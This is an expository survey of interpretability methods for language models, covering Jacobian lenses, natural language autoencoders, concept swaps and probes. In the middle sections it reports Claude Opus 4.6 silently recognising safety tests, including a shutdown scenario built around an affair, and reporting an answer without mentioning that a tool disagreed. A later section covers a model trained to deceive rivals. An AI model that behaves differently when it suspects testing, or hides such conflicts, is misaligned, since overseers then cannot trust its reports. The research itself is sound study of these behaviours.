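Nanda defends something closer to the occurrent reading. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he compares the Jacobian with linear regression, the kind of fitting behind the tuned lens. Regression estimates what the final layer will contain, given that the model is now representing basketball, so it includes whatever later layers tend to compute from basketball. The Jacobian measures what the model would be more likely to output if its representation of basketball were infinitesimally stronger on an arbitrary prompt. Nanda argues that such a small change cannot trigger new associations, so the model just outputs the contents of its activations "without any further processing".

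The chain rule of calculus shows how far this argument goes. If we consider one position and ignore attention, each layer $k$ computes $h_k = h_{k-1} + f_k(h_{k-1})$, and the Jacobian is a product:

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = (I + D_L)(I + D_{L-1})\cdots(I + D_{\ell+1})$$

where $D_k$ is the derivative of what layer $k$ adds. If no later layer responded to the nudge, every $D_k$ would be zero and the product would be the identity, which gives the logit lens. Everything that the Jacobian lens adds to the logit lens therefore comes from the responses of later layers.

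Those responses are a limited kind of processing. Suppose an MLP looks up "Paris" when it detects enough of "France". On most prompts in the corpus this lookup is off, and a tiny increase in "France" won't switch it on, so it contributes little to the average. By contrast, a conversion that later layers carry out on nearly every prompt is fully included. "Without any further processing" is therefore a little too strong, because the lens includes what later layers routinely do to any activation. It does leave out the processing that only a large change would trigger, which still explains why it can show "Mars" in layers where the tuned lens already shows "red".

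Another result favours the dispositional description. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions of the lens that count only the effect on the present token or only the effect on later ones. Nanda points out that the versions restricted to a single token did only mildly better than the logit lens in the numerical tests, although Gurnee and colleagues judged them better by eye in earlier layers. Most of the measured advantage comes from including future tokens. This fits the example of "basketball" at "Jordan", because the model is unlikely to say "basketball" immediately but may well say it later.

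### How reliable are the readouts?

To test the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as an unnamed planet or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. They checked how often each lens placed the concept among its top words at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and on passages that hint at a concept, and substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was punctuation or a line break. A Jacobian lens computed from as few as ten prompts beat both alternatives.

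These tests depend on an assumption about which concept the model should be computing. Gurnee and colleagues instead controlled the concept by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. In larger trials of this kind, the target concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. This is good evidence that readouts track the model's present state, since the copied text was the same either way. But mentioning the concept without telling the model to think about it had nearly as strong an effect, so "orange" in a readout doesn't establish that the model is concentrating on oranges.

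Anthropic asked Nanda to review an advance draft of the work, and he and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Their lens, built from 25 prompts, recovered intermediate concepts in the multilingual and misspelling tests and had moderate success when the model was instructed to hold something in mind. The multi-step factual questions gave ambiguous results. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks may be due to experimenter error or a less capable model. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses.

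The Jacobian lens did worse in a test on two much smaller and older models, which measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. On GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, it ranked the token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million, it did so at 22 of 23 layers, and at the remaining layer the two ranks differed by one place. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence cut its average early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

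This result alone is weak evidence about whether the lens can find unspoken concepts, because predicting the next token is the one task on which Gurnee and colleagues had also found the Jacobian lens to be worst. A second GPT-2 test is more troubling. It looked at words one to five places ahead, which ought to suit a lens that averages over future outputs, but the Jacobian lens still did worse, by 8 to 9 nats at each distance on the small model. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 8 nats means a probability about 3,000 times lower. However, the lens's scores are not calibrated probabilities, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Nobody in this exchange has shown that the Jacobian lens recovers intermediate concepts in models this small.

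A lens that doesn't use the activation can still score well by rank, because common tokens are often correct. In the same tests, a Jacobian lens with all but the largest 1% of its entries removed scored better than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top token on all 60 prompts was one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

The choice of lens can also change a study's findings. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which the Italian model Minerva-7B appeared to be suppressing a word. In the middle-to-late layers, the Jacobian lens identified 25 such prompts and the logit lens identified 21.

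### Missing words and noisy layers

The Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a model's plan to blackmail someone appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" for words that span several tokens. They collected passages that end just before a given word would appear, averaged the model's activations there, and used the average as that word's direction. This lens decoded "blackmail" in full, but it sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does.

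A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three, and a longer vocabulary wouldn't solve that problem. Chalmers's point about *kill* and *humans* applies here too. A list of active concepts is not a proposition, so a lens alone cannot show that a model is judging something to be true.

Readouts are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those early layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it. Results from a refinement called the R-lens suggest that the lens is at least part of the cause. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards through every layer above the activation, and errors can build up in the process. The R-lens treats certain factors in the normalisation steps and MLPs as constants during this backward calculation, but leaves the model's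 forward pass unchanged. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens produced "basketball" at the token "Jordan" at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens did so only at layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested.

In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) traced more of the noise to particular token positions, whose derivatives corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports eight clusters per layer. The method also includes the R-lens correction and filters out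 spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

Both refinements make it risky to infer that a concept is absent because the original lens doesn't show it. $J$ is the average effect of a small change, but once researchers hold some factors constant and drop the contexts that give poor readouts, the matrix no longer measures that effect exactly. The refined matrix may be a better guide to what the model is representing, though the argument for this now depends more on how well it performs in tests and less on what a derivative means.

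### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs instead of a ranked list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the original vector from the description alone.

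Training repeats the following steps on many activations:

1. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$.
2. The reconstructor turns $z$ into a vector $\hat{h}$.
3. The program computes the squared distance between the two, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$.
4. The reconstructor's weights change so as to reduce this distance.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to a small distance.

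The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These steps don't reward readable or truthful text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to work out what a language model reading a passage must be "thinking about" when the passage breaks off. A further penalty during reinforcement learning helped keep the text readable.

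This method measures something different from the Jacobian lens. $J$ depends on what an activation would cause, but an autoencoder is trained, without using the model's outputs, to produce text with enough information to rebuild the activation. It therefore fits information theories of content in philosophy, and its target is the present state. The method does not test whether the model is using what the text describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in one case by editing a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became "mouse", and adding the resulting change to Claude Opus 4.6's activations. This shifted the rhyme in about half of the attempts.

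### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Their main application was to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so. In one such test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut it down. In one run, its written reasoning never suggested that the scenario was a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

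To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions for those tokens. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among ordinary coding conversations, 2 of 50 counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

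The model's actual belief cannot be observed, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it. Besides comparing tests with real use, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. In a separate comparison on six evaluations, adding a vector for "being tested" to the model's activations raised the measure on all six, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

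Adding the vector is the weakest of these checks because it shows only that the autoencoder can detect a direction the researchers put there, not that it can detect a belief the model formed itself. The realistic rewrites are better evidence, but they also remove exam-like formatting, which a description might mention even if the model had drawn no conclusion from it. The grader had to separate mentions of formatting from signs of such a conclusion, and it agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's belief, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. In the scenario with Kyle, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

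Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, because the question could prompt the model to connect clues that it had not connected while responding. The question would then be a fink, like the device that makes a dead wire live just before something touches it. The verbalizer receives only one activation from the original run, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions from the whole conversation.

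### When the description is invented

The verbalizer can still make things up, because it is a full language model and could infer more than the activation contains. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with the text the model had been reading, they found a substantial rate of false claims, which training did not reduce. For one passage about Korean historical records, the description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific work the passage did not mention. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

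A reader with the original text can catch a book title invented in a description, but has no text against which to check a claim that the model suspects a trick. The error rates for claims about the input may therefore not carry over to claims about the model's thinking. This is more worrying because the verbalizer first learned to describe activations from summaries in which Claude guessed what a model must be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt for those summaries "deliberately leads the witness". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, nevertheless presents the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

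A lens only multiplies by a fixed matrix, so it has less scope to introduce false details, but its output is also less informative. To check the richer descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for support from a separate method. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis, which traced how internal features influenced the output, confirmed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question and that this affected its output more than the tool's result did.

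## When a lens shows a word, is the model using that concept?

A lens may show "basketball" at the token "Jordan" because the model is about to answer with it, or because it retrieved the concept but won't use it. The readout can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to intervene on the model to tell them apart. Gurnee and colleagues did this in many experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. In some, the model used a concept the lens showed. In others, the lens showed a concept that made no difference to the output, or the output depended on information the lens did not show.

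### Exchanging two concepts

Let $v_s$ be the Jacobian lens's direction for "spider" at some layer, and $v_t$ its direction for "ant". Any activation $h$ then consists of some amount of each, plus a remainder $r$ at right angles to both:

$$h = c_s v_s + c_t v_t + r$$

The swap exchanges the two amounts and keeps the remainder:

$$h' = c_t v_s + c_s v_t + r$$

If the activation contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", the swap takes away four units of "spider" and adds four of "ant".

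Finding the amounts takes some care, because the directions for related words overlap. Suppose $v_s = (1, 0)$ and $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(5.6, 0.8)$ contains five units of the first and only one of the second, but its inner product with the second is 4. The researchers therefore put both directions into a matrix $V$ and use its pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$, which finds the pair of amounts that jointly fit the activation best:

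$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The model then computes the rest of the run as usual.

If the model is using a concept, swapping it for another should produce a particular new answer, which is the kind of expected change that Harding's Use criterion requires. By contrast, if deleting "spider" spoiled an answer about legs, the deletion might simply have damaged the model.

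### Steps that the model never says

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the top answer became "6".

They repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps also changed what the model planned to write. Sonnet 4.5 completed a rhyming couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the line. When they swapped in "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending was affecting the words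 before it.

These swaps might work only because the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8", so swapping it for "ant" brings in a little of "6". Nanda considers a more general version of this explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with a "capital city" direction and arrive at Paris without first working out that the country is France.

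To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. If swapping the intermediate worked only by bringing in part of the answer, both swaps should start working at the same depth, but the intermediate swaps took effect a median of about 17% earlier. Nanda accepts this as evidence against the "Frenchness" explanation in Claude. But in his own test on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. He suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, for which swapping the intermediate may bring in part of the answer. A successful intermediate swap on an easy question is therefore weak evidence of an intermediate step unless the test also compares it with swapping the answer.

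An arithmetic problem gives a clearer result. Sonnet 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which is 49, and the lens showed the intermediate results, 21 and 42. Swapping 42 for 63 pushed the model towards 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 pushed it towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which result it replaced, so the later layers must have been calculating with it.

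Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, even though the model must have used both. This makes failed swaps hard to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers took sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and number words, such as what France's capital or continent is, and swapped the subject of each question for another. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. At normal strength, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers by a route that the lens doesn't read, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. Either way, a failed swap shows only that the output did not depend on the concept *in the form that the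 lens reads*, so the model may still have been using the concept.

### Present, but the output doesn't depend on it

In the clearest case of a concept that is present but unused, the model read eight passages, each in a language that the passage made obvious but never named. The researchers set four kinds of task:

- **Explicit report**: name the language.
- **Flexible inference**: answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it.
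- **Continuation**: carry on with the passage.
- **Anomaly detection**: say whether the passage changes language partway through.

The name of the language appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped it for another language across the tokens of the question. When they swapped in French for a Spanish passage, the model reported that the language was French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola", and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It still noticed a French sentence within the Spanish text, although that sentence should have seemed normal if the model had been relying on the swapped word. Across the eight passages, reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and anomaly detection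 hardly changed.

A researcher who saw only the readouts might have said that the model was "thinking about Spanish" in all four tasks. That would be true in the sense that "Spanish" was present in each, but in two of them the output did not depend on that representation.

The model must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish, and it must also encode that information in a form that the swap didn't change. The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model may also have drawn on "Spanish" at the tokens of the passage. "Unused" here describes one representation of the language at certain tokens, not all of the model's information about the language.

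A concept's role can also vary between layers. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 sentences that hint at something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and a visit to the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction between 38% and 54% of the model's depth barely affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. Removing the direction between 75% and 92% made "France" less likely under both instructions. The earlier representation therefore helped the model avoid the word but was not needed for saying it. Whether the model "is using" France depends on the task and on which layers are meant.

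### In use, but missing from the lens

A model continuing a text with fixed-width lines has to track the width to know where to break each line. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on eleven passages with three different instructions. In every case they swapped each number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows their example passage.

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Output | Output after the swap |
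|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks lines at about the right column | Same line breaks |
| Give the width | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the width | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every passage. Numbers appeared in the lens most often when the model had to give the first letter, although it never output a number in that task. There, the model needed the count for a further step, and the count appeared in a form the lens could detect.

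The unchanged line breaks in the first row are weak evidence, because if an activation contains almost none of the direction for "forty-six", swapping that amount for another changes almost nothing. The evidence that the model was using the width is that it broke the lines in the right places.

The same thing happens with grammar. Before giving the model one passage, the researchers asked it to predict the next word. It correctly chose an adjective, "unacceptable", but the lens never showed "adjective". When they asked for the part of speech instead, the lens showed words for "adjective" at three positions in the same passage. Only the question had changed, so it must have caused the difference.

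A lens can also show the name of a property that the text doesn't have. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also measured how closely the activations resembled those for real Python code, after removing everything that the lens reads, and this separate measure barely changed. Across four kinds of property, such an instruction typically raised the label in the lens by several standard deviations but changed the separate measure by no more than about one. Text that really had the property changed the separate measure by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense changed the measure for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

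Gurnee and colleagues compare the missing counts to blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual system can guess an object's location better than chance while denying that they see it. The comparison fits the behaviour, since in both cases information affects what the person or model does without being available for report at that moment. Unlike a blindsight patient, though, the model can report the width as soon as someone asks for it.

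### Reportable only when asked

To find a concept that the model could report but wasn't about to say, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that its activations might contain an implanted thought and asked it to report any it detected. They then added the direction for "lightning" to its activations throughout the user's message. The model didn't say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it described the thought, although the direction had been present since the user's message. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the right one in most trials.

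Until that point, "lightning" could have produced a report, but nothing had triggered one. The report also depended on later retrieval. Gurnee and colleagues identified attention heads that copy lens directions from one position to another, and switched off the 1% of heads that did this most strongly. The rate at which the model reported an added concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

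The researchers inserted "lightning" themselves, so the experiment shows what such an activation *would* do, but not how often such activations occur in ordinary runs. The unaltered prompt gave a hint of a natural case. The lens showed "elephant" at a comma in the user's message, and when the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely next word was "elephant".

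### How much of an activation does the lens read?

The lens captures only a small part of what an activation contains. The researchers recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" for many concepts, and subtracted from each activation the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each resulting vector with a combination of 16 lens directions. This combination accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance.

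To compare the two parts, they asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the lens direction for the model's own choice, "Soccer", with the one for "Rugby" made it say "Rugby". In the full test, a swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs:

| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 88% |
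| The lens component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

They then repeated the swaps of the remainder while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unaltered run, and the success rate fell from 5% to zero. The earlier successes had apparently come from later layers turning the remainder back into something the lens could read.

The comparison shows which part of the activation has more effect on a report for its size. It doesn't measure how much each part contributes in an ordinary run, so it doesn't show that the 93% of the activation outside the lens component is idle. The researchers scaled both parts to the same magnitude. A component with 6.5% of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the scaling made it nearly four times as strong relative to the remainder as it would normally be. The task also favored the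 lens component, because the model had to say a word and the lens directions come from effects on which words the model says.

A second comparison is less circular because the concept was an unspoken step rather than the word the model had to say. For 90 questions with one such step, the researchers found a direction for the concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. The lens component explained roughly 10–15% of this direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they held the lens coordinates fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6%. So, at least on questions of this type, the part that matters most for saying a concept also matters most for reasoning with it.

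The remainder clearly matters for other tasks. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions, except those for words the model was likely to output next. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step to nearly zero. But the model did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text.

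### Available or actually accessed?

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "global workspace", taken from a theory of consciousness, for the contents that the lens reads. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues claim that models have a small set of representations "available for report, modulation, and flexible internal reasoning". They take no position on whether models have experiences, and do not claim that models share the full architecture that the theory attributes to the brain.

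The philosopher Ned Block's definition of access consciousness includes both an event and a disposition. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition, on which an access-conscious state is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for the rational control of action, including reporting. The broadcast has already happened and makes the state available to other processes, but they need not have used it.

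Dehaene and Naccache (2026), the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, also combine the two. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they write that the lens finds information that the model is "poised to report on, should it be asked". They think the Spanish passage fits their theory, because the swap changed flexible behaviour but not routine behaviour. However, they hold that information in the brain becomes available through ignition, a sudden, all-or-none increase in activity. A disposition to report would not be enough to show that ignition had occurred.

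In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown ignition. A later experiment mixed the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply as the mixture changed. Dehaene and Naccache added this result to their commentary but kept their statement that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The experiment does at least measure something that happens during a run, which an average over other contexts cannot show.

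The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), where he describes the lens as measuring "a disposition toward report", or, because of the averaging, "smeared reportability". He argues that Gurnee and colleagues drop most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability, which makes finding a workspace trivial. He reads ignition as just the model committing to an interpretation, and broadcasting as just later layers being more likely to use highly reportable information. He also points out that the researchers exclude the last layers, where readouts match the coming output, and that they call this boundary "somewhat post-hoc".

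Hoel is right about what the lens measures, but the swaps are separate experiments, and their results don't follow from the definition of the lens. "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the lens across the four tasks, yet only two of the tasks depended on it, a difference that a measure of reportability could not have predicted. Directions that matter for reporting also didn't have to matter for reasoning. Nanda notes that a model could plausibly have represented its intermediate steps completely differently from its output words, and finds it surprising that the two are so closely related. Hoel grants that reportability may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

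Butlin and colleagues divide the claim into parts. They find strong evidence for a *privileged set* of representations that the model can report, manipulate and use flexibly. They want more evidence for a *privileged stream*, in which shared mechanisms bind these representations together, and for a workspace with all the features the theory describes. They also expect the lens to be only an approximation, since a real workspace might contain one representation for "dog" where the vocabulary has several tokens. The evidence for a privileged set concerns what a model can do with these representations, and doesn't establish which of them it used in a particular run.

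## What does a successful probe show about the model's current state?

A probe predicts a label the researcher has chosen, such as whether a statement is true, whereas a decoding lens ranks words. Researchers can therefore use probes to look for properties that no single word names, but only those they have thought to label.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

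$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation $h$. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, $b$ shifts the total, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it to a value $p$ between 0 and 1. If $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the total after the shift is 1.5 and $p$ is about 82%.

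Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model's own weights alone. Let $y$ be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Training reduces the average of this loss:

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)\,\big]$$

With $p$ at 82%, the loss is 0.20 if the statement is true and 1.70 if it is false, so the loss is high for confident mistakes. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Jansma (*Truth is not a direction*, 2026) used this difference to build a truth probe for the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 120 labelled sentences. The probe was right on 94% of 36 new sentences, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

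Researchers often report a score called AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe's score is only meaningful on examples that weren't used to build the probe, which includes choosing its layer. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) applied truth probes to eight models and picked each model's layer by accuracy on ordinary test statements. It warns that those accuracies are therefore not independent evidence for the chosen layer.

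### What the label describes

Suppose a probe predicts an athlete's sport from the activation at the athlete's name. The label is the athlete's actual sport, so it doesn't depend on the model's later output. If the probe does well on new athletes, the activation carries information about the sport at that point in the run. This supports only a weak claim about what the model is representing now, because the model may not be using that information.

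Other labels describe what the model does later, such as whether it goes on to refuse, lie or cheat. A probe trained on these labels predicts later behavior. If a model refuses most questions about explosives, a probe for refusal can be accurate by detecting explosives, even before the model represents a refusal. When the probe predicts a refusal, it means that similar activations usually came before a refusal in the training examples. That is a claim about what the model is disposed to do, and it depends on the new situation being similar enough to those examples.

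Probes can recover a fact about the input and predict the model's output from the same activations. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gave Google's Gemma 4 31B small decision problems in which it had to answer A or B, and recorded its activations just before the answer. Linear probes could recover the difference in reward between the two options. They could also predict which option the model would choose, with 97% to 100% accuracy. The choice predictions were more accurate, but they don't show that the model represented its decision separately from the rewards. If a model chooses the larger reward, a probe can predict its choice from the reward information alone.

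A label can also be ambiguous without the researcher noticing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer allies truthfully and deceive rivals. With allies, the true answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe trained only on those exchanges could learn to detect either one. When tested on exchanges with rivals, such a probe had an AUROC near zero, meaning it ranked false above true in almost every comparison, apparently because it had learned to detect the model's answer. The truth was still decodable, since a probe trained on both kinds of exchange separated true from false perfectly.

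### Other explanations for a good score

A probe may also do well because it has memorised its training labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using any information about the role "walk" plays in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. The researcher assigns each distinct word a random tag and keeps it fixed, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. A second probe then learns these meaningless tags. The language model can't have learned the random assignment, so any success is supposed to come from the probe. They define selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

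$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on the real tags and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25 points, so it gives better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

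Selectivity is hard to interpret. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task removes the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same random tag every time, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one. The random tags depend on which word is present, so a probe can learn them more easily from activations that identify the word clearly.

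Control tasks also don't show whether an activation encodes part of speech or only the word's identity, even when the probe hasn't memorised anything. Many words are almost always nouns or almost always verbs, so a probe can work out the part of speech from an activation that only identifies the word. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the model represents grammar as well.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the usual probe. Their encoding probe predicts the activation from known features of the input, such as word identity and part of speech. They measure its error as the fraction of variance left unexplained, then leave out one set of features, fit the probe again and see how much the error rises. If part of speech only repeats what word identity already provides, leaving it out makes no difference. In BERT, leaving out the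 grammatical features increased the error, although leaving out word meaning increased it more. So word identity, at least as these features capture it, does not fully explain why researchers can decode grammar from BERT.

The encoding probe also lets researchers compare features. On the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these are different tasks, so the figures don't show which feature shapes the activations more. In the encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more. The two methods differed most on a version of the model trained to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, but leaving speech sounds out of the encoding probe barely affected the reconstruction, while leaving out the speaker removed nearly all of it.

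Shen and colleagues stress that their probe is still observational. A feature can account for much of an activation without affecting the output, and a small part of an activation, such as the component the Jacobian lens reads, can affect it a great deal. Measuring a feature's share of the variance therefore can't replace testing whether the model uses it.

### Decodable but not in use

An activation can contain thousands of numbers, and the later layers of the model respond more to some directions than others. Training a probe can find any direction that separates the labels, including one that later layers ignore or one that is only correlated with what they respond to. In either case, the probe can predict the label, but changing the activation along that direction would have little effect on the model's output.

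Researchers can hold the needle still by removing the probe's direction from the activation:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Removing the component of the model's activation $h$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$ leaves an activation $h'$ with $w \cdot h' = 0$, so the probe gives every text the same score. If the model's answers stay the same when $h'$ replaces $h$, they did not depend on what the probe was detecting along $w$.

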